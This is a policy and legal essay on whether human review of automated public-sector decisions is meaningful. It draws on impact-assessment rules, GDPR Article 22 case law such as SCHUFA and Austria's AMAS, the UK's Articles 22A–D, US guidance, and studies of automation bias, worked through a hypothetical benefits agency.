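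Before launch, the benefits agency must judge how reversible the harm from its tool would be. That judgment can put the tool at level II or level III and change the agency's staffing needs tenfold. The agency could argue for level II because it can repay money that it wrongly withheld. A claimant who lost a flat while waiting for the money would argue for level III. Under the 2023 rules, level II would let the tool decide every claim by itself. Level III would require a person to make the final decision on all 10,000 claims, unless the agency could treat the payment of unflagged claims as a separate decision with less impact. If its five officers had to decide all 10,000, they would have 4.2 minutes per claim, and the agency would need 50 officers to keep the present 42 minutes.

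The 2023 version also covered contracts for proprietary software. The supplier had to give the department every released version of the software, and the government kept the right to test it and to let outsiders audit it. If an agency forgets to negotiate such rights, the supplier may treat the relevant version as a trade secret during an appeal.

### When nobody can review a case in time

Rules that require a person to make the final decision don't suit every service. The fourth principle of the UK Government's AI Playbook calls for meaningful human control at the right stages. Under this principle, departments that cannot review a chatbot's answers in real time must use testing and later checks instead.

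The same reasoning applies to the 9,000 claims that the benefits agency pays without review. People can control how the tool handles these claims by choosing the threshold, testing it on old claims whose errors are already known, and deciding in advance how many errors are too many. These steps control the error rate but do not help a claimant whose case the tool gets wrong, so the agency also has to plan how that person can reach an official who can reconsider the case.

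### England's exam grades in 2020

In England in 2020, the most damaging choices about school grading came before any pupil had a grade to dispute. The government cancelled that summer's school exams because of the pandemic. According to evidence before a UK Parliament committee, the education secretary directed the exams regulator, Ofqual, on 31 March to have final grades calculated by a set method and to develop an appeals process.

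Ofqual had good reasons for adjusting teachers' own assessments. It told the committee that teachers vary considerably in how generously they grade, and that relying on their assessments alone might make social disadvantage worse. In its consultation, 89% of respondents agreed or strongly agreed with the aims of its statistical approach.

Teachers ranked their pupils in each subject. For larger groups, Ofqual's model then used the school's past results, adjusted for the pupils' earlier attainment, to calculate how many of each grade the school should receive. It assigned these grades in rank order. If the model allotted no top grades to a class of 20, the best pupil in that class could not get one, however good their work was.

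An official who checked this pupil's grade might have found that the calculation was correct. There was no exam paper to mark again, and raising the grade would have departed from the distribution the model was meant to produce. The fault lay in letting a school's history limit the grade an individual pupil could get, and more reviewers on results day would not have fixed that. The time to object was when Ofqual chose the method, but as the previous section described, its external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied it.

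The appeals process didn't fix the problem either. On 15 August, two days after A-level results came out, Ofqual published criteria for using mock exam grades in appeals, then withdrew them. The regulators soon abandoned the approach. Education Business' *Code used to calculate qualification grades in summer 2020 published* reports that students kept their calculated grades only in the few cases where these were higher than the teacher's.

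Carelessness is too simple an explanation for the problems with the grades. *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, a review by the Office for Statistics Regulation, examined the grading models of all four UK countries. The journalist Billy Camden reported its finding that regulators and exam boards had "worked with integrity" but had not fully communicated the models' limits. One witness told the parliamentary committee that standardisation had made grades fairer, but not enough for people to accept them. It may have made them fairer on average. But the public had endorsed only general aims, from which few people could have foreseen what would happen to a strong pupil at a school with weak past results. Ofqual could have worked through that pupil's case before it settled on the method, and asked what evidence could change the grade.

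### Paperwork or a real check?

Ofqual's consultation gives reason to doubt all these procedures, because an institution can assess, consult and document thoroughly and still launch a system that nobody can put right. The institution usually fills in the forms itself, often after it has decided what it wants to do. A Canadian department that scores its own project has an interest in giving it a low level. In the EU, the July 2026 amendments let deployers copy or cross-refer to parts of their data protection assessment, and the AI Office will supply a template. This avoids repetition, but it also makes it easier to complete the assessment without thinking about the system.

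Some evidence supports this worry. Open Rights Group's legal opinion on the asylum tools finds no adequate assessment of how they affect the quality of decisions or how much they discriminate, although the Playbook's principles call for proper assurance. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's own third review of the directive found "critical gaps" and "blind spots" that limited the directive's effectiveness.

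An assessment can change what an institution does if its answers have consequences. In Canada, a higher score requires outside experts, more senior approval and a human decision-maker. Departments must also publish the results, so outsiders can challenge a score that looks too low. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also calls for a new assessment after significant modifications to a system. Article 27 has less force because a worrying answer doesn't by itself stop the launch, but the assessment gives the regulator a written account to compare with practice. If the benefits agency reports spending 42 minutes on each flagged claim and its logs later show four, it will have to explain the difference.

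This reply is persuasive only if the assessment comes early enough to affect the decision. The Canadian directive's 2023 version required departments to consult their lawyers from the concept stage, but to complete the impact assessment only before production. Article 27 likewise requires its assessment before deployment, when an agency may already have paid for the software and promised the minister a launch date. The benefits agency should therefore draft its assessment before it signs the contract, while it can still choose a different tool or none.

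## When a decision counts as taken by a person

Institutions often defend an AI system by arguing that an official takes the final decision, so the decision is not automated. If this argument succeeds, the institution avoids the special limits that EU and UK law put on solely automated decisions.

The benefits agency can't argue that an officer decided the 9,000 claims a month that no officer sees. The argument is at least plausible for the 1,000 flagged claims. If a claimant complains that the tool refused her claim, the agency can reply that an officer signed the refusal. The signature supports the agency's argument only if the officer had the authority to decide otherwise, had the relevant information, considered her claim, and could have departed from the flag in practice.

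| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Written rules let officers clear a flag by themselves | Only a manager may clear a flag |
| Information | The officer sees the payslips and the claimant's explanation | The screen shows only "high risk" |
| Consideration | The officer's notes refer to the facts of the claim | The officer signs refusals within seconds |
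| Freedom in practice | Officers clear flags regularly and nobody objects | Managers demand a justification for every cleared flag |

The agency can prove the first premise with a written rule. For the other three it needs evidence of how officers work, and the share of flags they uphold is a good place to start. If the officers judged every flagged claim correctly, they would uphold 300 flags and clear 700. If they upheld 950, at least 650 of those flags would be wrong, and the agency would struggle to show that anyone had considered the claims.

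### Article 22 and the "token gesture"

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) treats this right as a ban, so an institution can breach it even if nobody complains.

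A benefits agency would normally need the second exception, since it doesn't pay benefits under a contract and claimants who need the money can hardly refuse consent. The law that authorises the decisions must also protect the people affected, at least by letting them give their own view, contest the decision and get a person to intervene.

Read literally, "solely" would let an institution escape the ban by having somebody click a button. European data protection authorities rejected this reading in their 2018 guidelines, which warn against "fabricating human involvement". The guidelines require meaningful oversight, not a "token gesture", by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. These requirements cover the first three premises fairly directly. The guidelines' warning about staff who routinely apply the machine's result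 implies the fourth.

The guidelines don't bind courts, and Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording it to list the conditions under which institutions may take solely automated decisions, keeping the same three grounds. An agency should check whether lawmakers have adopted the change before it relies on the older text. The proposed wording also doesn't define "solely", so institutions and courts would still have to ask what the official contributed.

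### When the score is the decision

The CJEU first interpreted Article 22 in 2023, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers took the actual decisions.

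In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU rejected this defence. Article 22 applies to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect. The Court found the word "decision" broad enough to include a calculated score, and SCHUFA produced the score automatically. The score also had a significant effect, since the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The score therefore counts as a decision in itself if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

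The Court wanted to close a loophole. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would escape the rules even though its score largely determined the outcome. A customer who demanded an explanation from the bank would also learn little, because the bank generally doesn't know how SCHUFA arrived at the score.

Under this ruling, an institution cannot defend itself merely by showing that a person acts after the machine. It must also show how much that person's decision depends on the score. The four premises still help with this, since an officer who weighs a flag against payslips and a claimant's explanation is probably not drawing strongly on the flag. But the Court set no threshold. If the benefits agency's officers upheld 950 of 1,000 flags from a tool that is usually wrong, the flag would very likely count as the decision. It would not if they upheld 300, and at 600 the answer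 would depend on what else the officers had considered.

The benefits agency could argue that its case is different because SCHUFA and the bank were separate companies, and the Court's worry about a loophole concerned a three-party arrangement. A public body that runs its own tool can explain both the score and the outcome. This distinction did not persuade Austria's highest administrative court, which applied the ruling to a single public body two weeks later.

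### Austria's job-seeker scores

The Austrian employment service developed AMAS, a system to estimate each jobseeker's chances of finding work. It used data such as age, gender, education, health and caring duties to sort people into groups with high, medium or low prospects, which affected what help they could get. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, people in the lowest group could still get 90–95% of support measures, but not expensive specialised training.

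In August 2020 the data protection authority banned use of the system from the start of 2021 unless the service could show a suitable legal basis. The authority accepted that internal rules gave advisers the final say, but argued that shorter appointments could lead them to adopt the score routinely. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban that December. It relied on the internal rules and treated the advisers' actual habits as a separate matter that was not part of the case.

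The authority appealed to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, the country's highest administrative court. In *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), the court held that the advisers' final say did not prevent the score from being an automated decision, since the bank in the SCHUFA case also had the final say. Training and instructions might show that advisers did not rely on the score alone, but the score could still be decisive. The court sent the case back because nobody had established how advisers were to use the score, what other factors they considered and how much weight those carried.

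The Federal Administrative Court ruled again on 1 September 2025, in case W256 2235360-1. It examined the advisers' role in more detail and found it substantial, so the system did not breach Article 22. The controls the court relied on, as PPC Land reports them, match the four premises quite well.

| Premise | Controls at the Austrian employment service |
|---|---|
| Authority | Advisers could correct the score and sometimes had to; the system could not overwrite their corrections |
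| Information | Advisers saw an explanation of each classification, could ask a specialist in their office to check it, and learned in training to consider factors the system ignored, such as debt and housing |
| Consideration | Advisers interviewed every jobseeker before assessing their prospects, and recorded any disagreement |
| Freedom in practice | Offices tracked how often advisers changed scores, so that managers could step in if they routinely accepted them; ombudsmen handled complaints |

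The interview is probably the most valuable of these controls, because it gives the adviser information that the system doesn't have. An adviser who sees only the system's data can do little more than repeat its calculation. Tracking corrections also matters, because it helps managers notice when the other controls have stopped working.

The evidence on the fourth premise looks weaker. The authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt an algorithm's recommendations, but the court found "no indications" that advisers would treat the score as decisive, given the guidelines and controls. PPC Land's account gives no figure for how often advisers changed a score, which would have been much better evidence. The Polish jobseeker system showed that formal authority can be hard to use in practice.

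The employment service won its case too late to save the system. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) presents the ruling as supporting the system's continued use, but VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the service had to delete all the system's data and that the project is over. The ruling may not settle the law either. According to Eurofound, the court did not allow an ordinary appeal, but the authority could still bring an extraordinary one.

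### The UK's rules since February 2026

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. Article 22B restricts some of these decisions, Article 22C requires safeguards for them, and Article 22D lets ministers specify in regulations what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

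The UK's starting point is now the opposite of the EU's. British institutions may generally take significant decisions by machine if they inform the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits apply when a decision uses sensitive data, such as health data. A public body then usually needs both a law that requires or authorises the decision and a reason of substantial public interest. Decisions on a disability benefit would almost certainly fall under these limits, while decisions on a benefit that depends only on income might not.

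The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains the new definition in draft guidance dated 31 March 2026. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) also contrasts meaningful involvement with a "token gesture". The reviewer should be able to influence the outcome, have the authority to change it, and understand the system's logic and limits. They should also take the relevant data into account and review the decision when doing so can still make a difference. The ICO wants the institution to record what the reviewer did.

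The draft requires a person to be involved before the institution applies the decision, so an appeal officer who corrects it a month later does not make the original decision a human one. People who designed the system don't count, because they never considered the individual case. Occasional spot checks are not enough either, since they leave some decisions unchecked.

The ICO lists approving a public benefit, as well as refusing one, among the decisions with a legal effect. Under the draft, all 9,000 payments on the benefits agency's unflagged claims are therefore significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, even though an auditor checks a sample of 90. The agency would have to tell these claimants about the automated decision and let them contest it. Most of them have just received their money, but any claimant whom the tool has paid too little needs these rights.

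For flagged claims, the British test may be easier to pass than the European one. In the ICO's example, an HR manager warns an employee about lateness after an automated clocking-in system flags them, and the decision has meaningful human involvement because the manager reviews the data first. A court following the SCHUFA ruling would also ask how strongly the manager drew on the flag. That ruling came after Brexit and doesn't bind British courts, but Article 22A requires institutions to consider how far they reach a decision by profiling, meaning automated evaluation of personal characteristics. Heavy reliance on scores should therefore count against them in Britain too.

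Under the ICO's draft, a result is not the system's own decision if the software simply applies a rule that a person has set, as when a shop's terminal rejects a type of card the shop doesn't accept. This makes sense for payment cards, but it is a weakness in the draft because an agency could use the same reasoning for a crude fixed rule that produces thousands of wrong debt notices, as the Robodebt scheme's did. The people who receive such notices need a human review just as much as people affected by a system's own decisions.

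### Durham's custody officers

Some researchers call a process "quasi-automation" when a person formally decides but does little more than confirm the machine's output. The term is easy to apply to an officer who approves every flag without reading it, but harder to apply to the police in Durham, in north-east England.

Durham's Harm Assessment Risk Tool classified people under arrest as having a high, moderate or low risk of reoffending within two years. Custody officers could use the result when considering someone for Checkpoint, a rehabilitation programme that offered a way to avoid prosecution. The programme was aimed at people with a moderate risk.

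On the first three premises, the officers look like real decision-makers. They had the authority, had met the person, and could have information that the tool lacked. The difficulty is the link between the forecast and the programme. If a "high" forecast ruled a person out, the officer could not offer a place however carefully they considered the case, and the policy would have made the score decisive. If the forecast was only one consideration, the decision was much more clearly the officer's. To find out which was true, one would need to know how often officers departed from the forecast and whether they did so in both directions, because an officer who only moves people to a stricter category does nothing for those whose risk the tool has overstated.

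Sections 50A to 50D of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, which took full effect on the same day in February 2026, apply to law enforcement in place of Articles 22A to 22D. They use the same definition of a solely automated decision, but cover only decisions with an adverse effect. They probably wouldn't cover an offer of a place on a programme like Checkpoint, but could cover a refusal that led to prosecution. The rules could therefore apply to one suspect and not another, even if police used the same forecasting tool for both.

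These sections also let a police force withhold the usual safeguards where necessary, for example to avoid prejudicing an investigation. The force must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. This protects the suspect less than review beforehand, because the suspect may not know that the decision was automated and cannot correct mistakes in it.

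### What the official should know about the tool

The British safeguards for automated decisions stop applying once a person is meaningfully involved, even if the tool strongly influences the outcome. In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, a post for the UK Constitutional Law Association on 2 December, Samiul Huq (2026) proposes to fill this gap with an older rule of English public law. Huq argues that under this rule, an authority that relies on an AI recommendation may have a duty to find out whether relying on the system is justified.

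The rule comes from a dispute about grammar schools in Tameside, near Manchester, in the 1970s. A newly elected council dropped its predecessor's plan to abolish selection and had to choose pupils for its grammar schools before the new school year. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary considered the council's course unreasonable and ordered it to carry out the old plan. He knew about the teachers' threat, but had not established whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without them. Lord Diplock, one of the judges, considered whether the education secretary had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. He concluded that the education secretary had not informed himself adequately.

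Huq applies the second part of this test to software. An official who relies substantially on a system's recommendation should have a sufficient basis for doing so. The authority therefore has to look into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. How much it must find out depends on the statute and on how heavily it relies on the system.

At the benefits agency, the most important fact of this kind is that seven in ten flags are false alarms. An officer could have full authority, read the whole file and still refuse a correct claim because she assumed the tool was nearly always right. On Huq's argument, the refusal might be unlawful if the agency had never measured the tool's accuracy. The argument therefore adds how often the tool is wrong to the relevant information in the second premise.

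The duty is less demanding than it sounds because, as Huq explains, later courts have left it mainly to the authority to decide what to investigate. A judge will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries made, not merely because further inquiry would have been sensible. An agency that had tested its tool once, on old claims, might well meet this standard. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that the standard is sufficient where AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests closer scrutiny where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq replies that the existing standard can adapt, because the more an authority relies on a system, the more central information about that system becomes to a rational decision.

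Craig's worry seems justified in practice. A claimant would have to show that the agency's ignorance made its decision irrational, and would probably need the agency's own test results to show it. Still, Huq's approach has an advantage over the data protection rules because it doesn't require anyone to prove that the human involvement was a sham. Even if its officer took the decision, the agency can still have to explain why the officer trusted the tool.

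### Canada covers the official's tools too

Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers any system that contributes to an administrative decision at any point, even when an officer makes the final decision. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's guide to the directive's scope, this includes systems that estimate the probability of fraud, recommend approval or refusal, or only summarise a client's information for the officer.

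The directive's main test is whether a system replaces or assists human judgment, so it doesn't cover a program that adds up published fees or applies an age limit set by regulation. The type of technology doesn't matter. Even a simple set of rules is covered if officials used their own judgment to devise it. This would make a scheme like Robodebt harder to exclude than under the ICO's draft. The directive also covers pilots as soon as their outputs affect real clients.

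The benefits agency's tool would clearly fall within this scope, for both flagged and unflagged claims. A manager could not exempt it by adding a signature at the end of the process. The quality of the officers' review would still matter a great deal, but the review would not excuse the agency from assessing the tool's impact first.

Such a broad rule makes departments do paperwork even for tools that may have little influence. This is manageable in Canada because the directive's requirements grow with the expected harm, so a low-impact system has few to meet. Article 22, however, bans whatever it covers unless an exception applies, so including every tool that informs an official would ban a lot of harmless software.

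The directive also excludes some systems regardless of how much a person is involved in the decision. It doesn't bind the Canada Revenue Agency, and it exempts national security systems and systems that departments acquired before April 2020 and haven't significantly modified since.

### A principal basis: the dispute over Homeland Security

The US federal government uses a narrower rule. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, defines an AI system as "high-impact" if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The memorandum requires extra safeguards for these systems, including an impact assessment, staff training and a chance to appeal, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive them.

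This wording has led to a dispute about the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs border control and immigration enforcement. In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Emily Froude (2026) criticises the department for declaring that several tools are not high-impact, although the memorandum presumes they are. Froude is an analyst at Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group that opposes much of the administration's policy. She says the department's reason is that it doesn't fully rely on the tools' outputs when it decides or acts.

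Froude's main example is a surveillance tower that scans the border, judges whether a moving object is likely to be a person and alerts agents. She quotes the department's defence that the AI merely alerts agents when something it has learned to recognise is in view. She replies that agents cannot watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where they go. An encounter with armed agents can have serious consequences for a migrant even before any arrest.

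The department's position is stronger for the arrest than for the dispatch. Agents who reach the spot can see for themselves whether the tower detected a person or a cow, and must then decide what to do on other grounds. But nobody at the scene can undo the choice to send them there. The memorandum covers "actions" as well as decisions, and refers to "a" principal basis, which need not be the only one. The tower's output could therefore be a principal basis for the dispatch even if agents don't fully rely on it.

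Froude also argues more broadly, and less convincingly, that people cannot review an AI output independently because they cannot unsee it. This is a fair warning about bias, but a tip from a colleague or a note in a file also influences whoever reads it. If any influence made an output a principal basis, the word "principal" would be redundant and the American rule would become the Canadian one. The Canadian rule might be better, but the memorandum does not contain it.

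The benefits agency faces the same choice about which decision to look at. An officer who carefully checks a flagged claim may well take the final decision on payment. But the tool alone selects who is reviewed, including 700 people each month whose claims are correct. If a review delays a claimant's rent money by three weeks, the flag has had a significant effect before any officer opens the file.

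The table shows how the four rules would probably treat the agency's tool, looking only at the decision on payment.

| How the agency handles the claim | EU Article 22 after SCHUFA | UK Article 22A | Canada's directive | US M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An officer checks the flag against other evidence | Not covered, unless the flag still largely determines the result | Not covered | Covered | Open to dispute |
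| An officer confirms the flag unread | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| The tool pays an unflagged claim | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The rules differ only in the first row, but an agency can easily describe a case in the second row as if it belonged in the first. Who checks the description therefore matters as much as the wording of the rule. In Austria, the data protection authority challenged the employment service's account, and the highest administrative court demanded findings about how advisers would use the score, whereas Homeland Security decided for itself how to classify its tools.

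## Whether human reviewers catch the system's errors

Even if a court accepts that an officer at the benefits agency really decided a claim, the officer may have decided it wrongly. Reviewing cases one by one protects claimants only if reviewers can tell when the tool is wrong and when it is right. Studies of whether people can do this in child welfare, hiring, lending, policing and the courts have had mixed results.

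The agency's officers have 42 minutes for each of the 1,000 flagged claims, and 700 of the flags are wrong. The table compares a month in which they clear 60% of the wrong flags with one in which they clear 10%. In both months they are assumed to uphold all 300 correct flags, which is generous.

| Per month | Officers clear 60% of wrong flags | Officers clear 10% of wrong flags |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags cleared | 420 | 70 |
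| Wrong flags still standing | 280 | 630 |
| Right flags upheld | 300 | 300 |
| Share of all flags upheld | 58% | 93% |
| Faulty claims the tool missed | 200 | 200 |

At the lower rate, review achieves very little. If the agency refused every flagged claim without review, 70% of the refusals would be wrong. After five people spend a month reviewing the claims, 68% of the refusals are still wrong. At the higher rate, the figure falls to 48%. The last row stays the same because officers never see those 200 claims.

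Officers can also fail to correct real errors that the AI flags, for instance by accepting a false explanation. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this failure in SNAP, the American food aid programme. It assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors that the AI flags. Raising this correction rate from 60% to 100% in the simulation increases the number of jurisdictions that reach the target for payment errors from 17 to 21 if staff review only flagged cases, and from 24 to 27 if they also carry out ordinary reviews. Improving the AI's detection rate by the same amount has almost the same effect. An agency could therefore gain about as much from better reviewers as from a better tool, although the 80% figure was assumed rather than measured.

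### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, as when an officer refuses a flagged claim even though the payslips in the file support it. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no warning. The benefits agency's procedure builds in errors of omission, because officers look only at flagged claims. People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and ignore advice that is better than their own judgment.

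Much of the classic evidence on automation bias is decades old and comes from cockpits and control rooms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the bias persists with newer AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, but that its strength varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions.

Public officials have trusted AI systems both too much and too little. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reports that London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct about three times as often as they actually were. American judges, by contrast, often depart from risk scores, typically for the worse. In several jurisdictions they overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants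 with the same score.

Officials themselves give a more reassuring account. When Thea Snow interviewed frontline staff about their algorithmic tools, most said they combined the tool with their own judgment. Fewer said they ignored it, and very few said they deferred to it. Interviews are weak evidence here, because people who defer to a machine often don't realise it.

Acceptance rates avoid this problem but are easy to misread. Spanish police are often said to keep the risk level suggested by VioGén, a tool that estimates whether a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again, in about 95% of cases. This may reflect automation bias, but as with the benefits officer who approves every flag, a high acceptance rate is strong evidence of careless review only if the tool is often wrong.

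In practice, the right answer is often unknown. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of hiring, where the provider and the deployer may disagree about what counts as a fair result. Without an agreed right answer, it is hard to show that the system misled the reviewer. The paper concludes that, for now, expert testimony seems to be the only workable way to prove this in a legal dispute.

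### Recruiters and bankers with a biased assistant

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the largest experiments on whether reviewers stop a system from discriminating. In summer 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany took part, as Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

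The researchers first had 528 members of the public do timed sums and play a game that measured how much borrowed money they would pay back. They used the results to train two kinds of AI. The "generic" one used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" one excluded both. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to, with advice from the generic AI, the fair AI or neither. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

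The professionals were just as likely to follow the generic AI, which discriminated, as the fair one, even though the researchers had told them that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate. Without advice, they somewhat favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they favoured men. The generic AI also made them less likely to choose Italians, while the fair AI didn't remove the bias by nationality.

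However, the participants did not always follow the AI's advice. Even when it rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always taking the advice, although the researchers had trained the AI on the same applicants, so it probably performed better than it would with new ones. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call the behaviour algorithm aversion. The professionals did not reject the advice selectively enough to stop the discrimination.

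Interviews with 13 participants offer a partial explanation. They saw their job as representing their employer, and put its interests above their own view of fairness. They also complained that nobody told them when to override the AI or whether their decisions had turned out well. In the Commission's own summary of the research, EU Policy Lab (2025) warns that human oversight may even perpetuate discrimination.

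The choices were artificial, since participants spent only a few minutes on 12 pairs of strangers and had no files to consult or applicants to talk to. They also worked in business, not government. Still, the experiment casts doubt on whether a warning alone is enough. If the benefits agency told its officers that the tool treats self-employed claimants too harshly, they might still follow it just as often for those claimants.

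### Advice that matches a stereotype

Reviewers may also follow a system more readily when its output fits what they already believe about a group, which researchers call selective adherence. This is more troubling than general overtrust because an agency's average error rate could look acceptable even when most of the wrong flags that reviewers miss are against members of one minority.

Gaudeul and colleagues cite Dutch experiments that tested for both problems. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias. In a second experiment, the researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic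 background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and the source of the prediction again made no significant difference.

A later round with Dutch civil servants found no selective adherence. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm harmed many families, so the officials may have been unusually alert to the risk. It is still unclear whether officials follow stereotyped advice when there has been no recent scandal. The experiments do suggest that replacing the algorithm with a human adviser would not remove this bias.

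### Child-welfare workers who saw wrong scores

The most encouraging evidence comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where staff on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report's risk from 1 to 20. Staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate the highest-risk reports, which are labelled "mandatory". The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed the tool wrong data, making some of the scores shown to staff too high or too low.

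De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this accident to see how staff responded to wrong scores. For 11,802 reports, they compared the score that staff saw with the one the tool should have shown.

The workers were good at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, but only about 30% of the others. They seem to have been right to investigate the underestimated reports, since more than half of those they investigated led the county to offer the family services, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

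Staff did less well with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports labelled mandatory and 57% of those that should not have had the label, so they were somewhat more sceptical of wrong labels but still followed most of them. Outside the highest band of scores, the researchers found no clear sign that staff noticed overestimates.

This difference matters for the benefits agency, where the officers' task is to catch flags on people who have done nothing wrong. If they upheld wrong flags at the 57% rate, 399 of the 700 wrong flags would stand, which is closer to the better month in the table than to the worse one. The comparison is rough, because a "wrong" label in Allegheny meant only that the correct score was below the cut-off, and some of those families may still have needed a visit. The Allegheny tool also predicted the future, whereas an officer can often find out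 whether a claimant's declared income is correct.

De-Arteaga and colleagues studied past decisions, so they could not test why the workers did as well as they did. They suggest it helped that staff could open the original records, which often contained the correct data, and had time to read them. The staff had also learned to judge reports before the tool existed. Staff turnover will remove this last advantage, because workers hired after the tool arrives may never have judged a report without a score.

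### Are people and AI better together?

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly ambitious aims for oversight. The first is handover, where a person takes over when the system fails. The second is error detection, where the person identifies wrong outputs and decides whether to override them. The third is synergy, where the person and the system together do better than either could alone.

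In experiments, people and AI working together rarely do better than the better of the two alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), which is usually considered a small gap. Working together improved results where people were better than the AI and worsened them where the AI was better.

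The benefits agency probably falls into the first group, because most of its tool's flags are wrong and an officer with payslips and 42 minutes should be able to do better. But if the agency bought a far more accurate tool, the same officers might start to introduce more errors than they removed. The second group has probably grown since Vaccaro and colleagues' results, because today's AI systems beat people at many more tasks.

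Review may still be useful even if pairs score low against this standard. The standard is the result of the person or the AI working alone, whichever is better, so a pair could fall short of the AI and still do much better than an unaided person. An agency may also want a person involved for reasons other than accuracy, for instance so that a claimant can explain her circumstances to someone who can take them into account.

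### Systems that write plausible text

Most of these studies concern systems that produce a score or a recommendation. Public institutions now also use language models to draft letters and summarise files, and a mistake in a fluent paragraph may be harder to spot than a wrong number. Researchers have so far done few experiments on how officials review such text, because they have concentrated on fields such as medicine and software.

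*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent, a system that works through several steps by itself. The agent sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes produced work with a hidden defect. The researchers tracked participants' eye movements and physiological signals as well as their results. Participants who missed the hidden defects were often very confident. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and some had that evidence but misread it.

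An official who reads a well-written draft refusal could fail in the same ways, for example by checking its spelling and legal references but not whether it leaves out a medical certificate. The comparison is limited because programmers can run their code to see whether it works, while a case officer has no equivalent test. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also points out that most research on oversight is conceptual or relies on artificial checking tasks. Little is known about how well experienced caseworkers review a language model's drafts over months of routine work.

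### Does a review requirement make bad systems acceptable?

Green argues that the evidence is a reason to stop treating human review as the main safeguard. He examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restricted solely automated decisions, while others called for officials to keep their discretion or for "meaningful" human involvement. He found little support for their shared assumption that people can reliably correct an algorithm.

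Green's second criticism is that if review does not work, requiring it does harm, because the requirement reassures the public and lets an agency adopt a tool that it could not otherwise defend. His example is Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin court sentenced after considering a score from a risk tool called COMPAS. The state's supreme court was worried about errors and bias in the tool, but in 2016 it allowed judges to use the scores as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that the court could not rely on both the tool's usefulness and its lack of influence, because a score can improve sentences only by influencing them.

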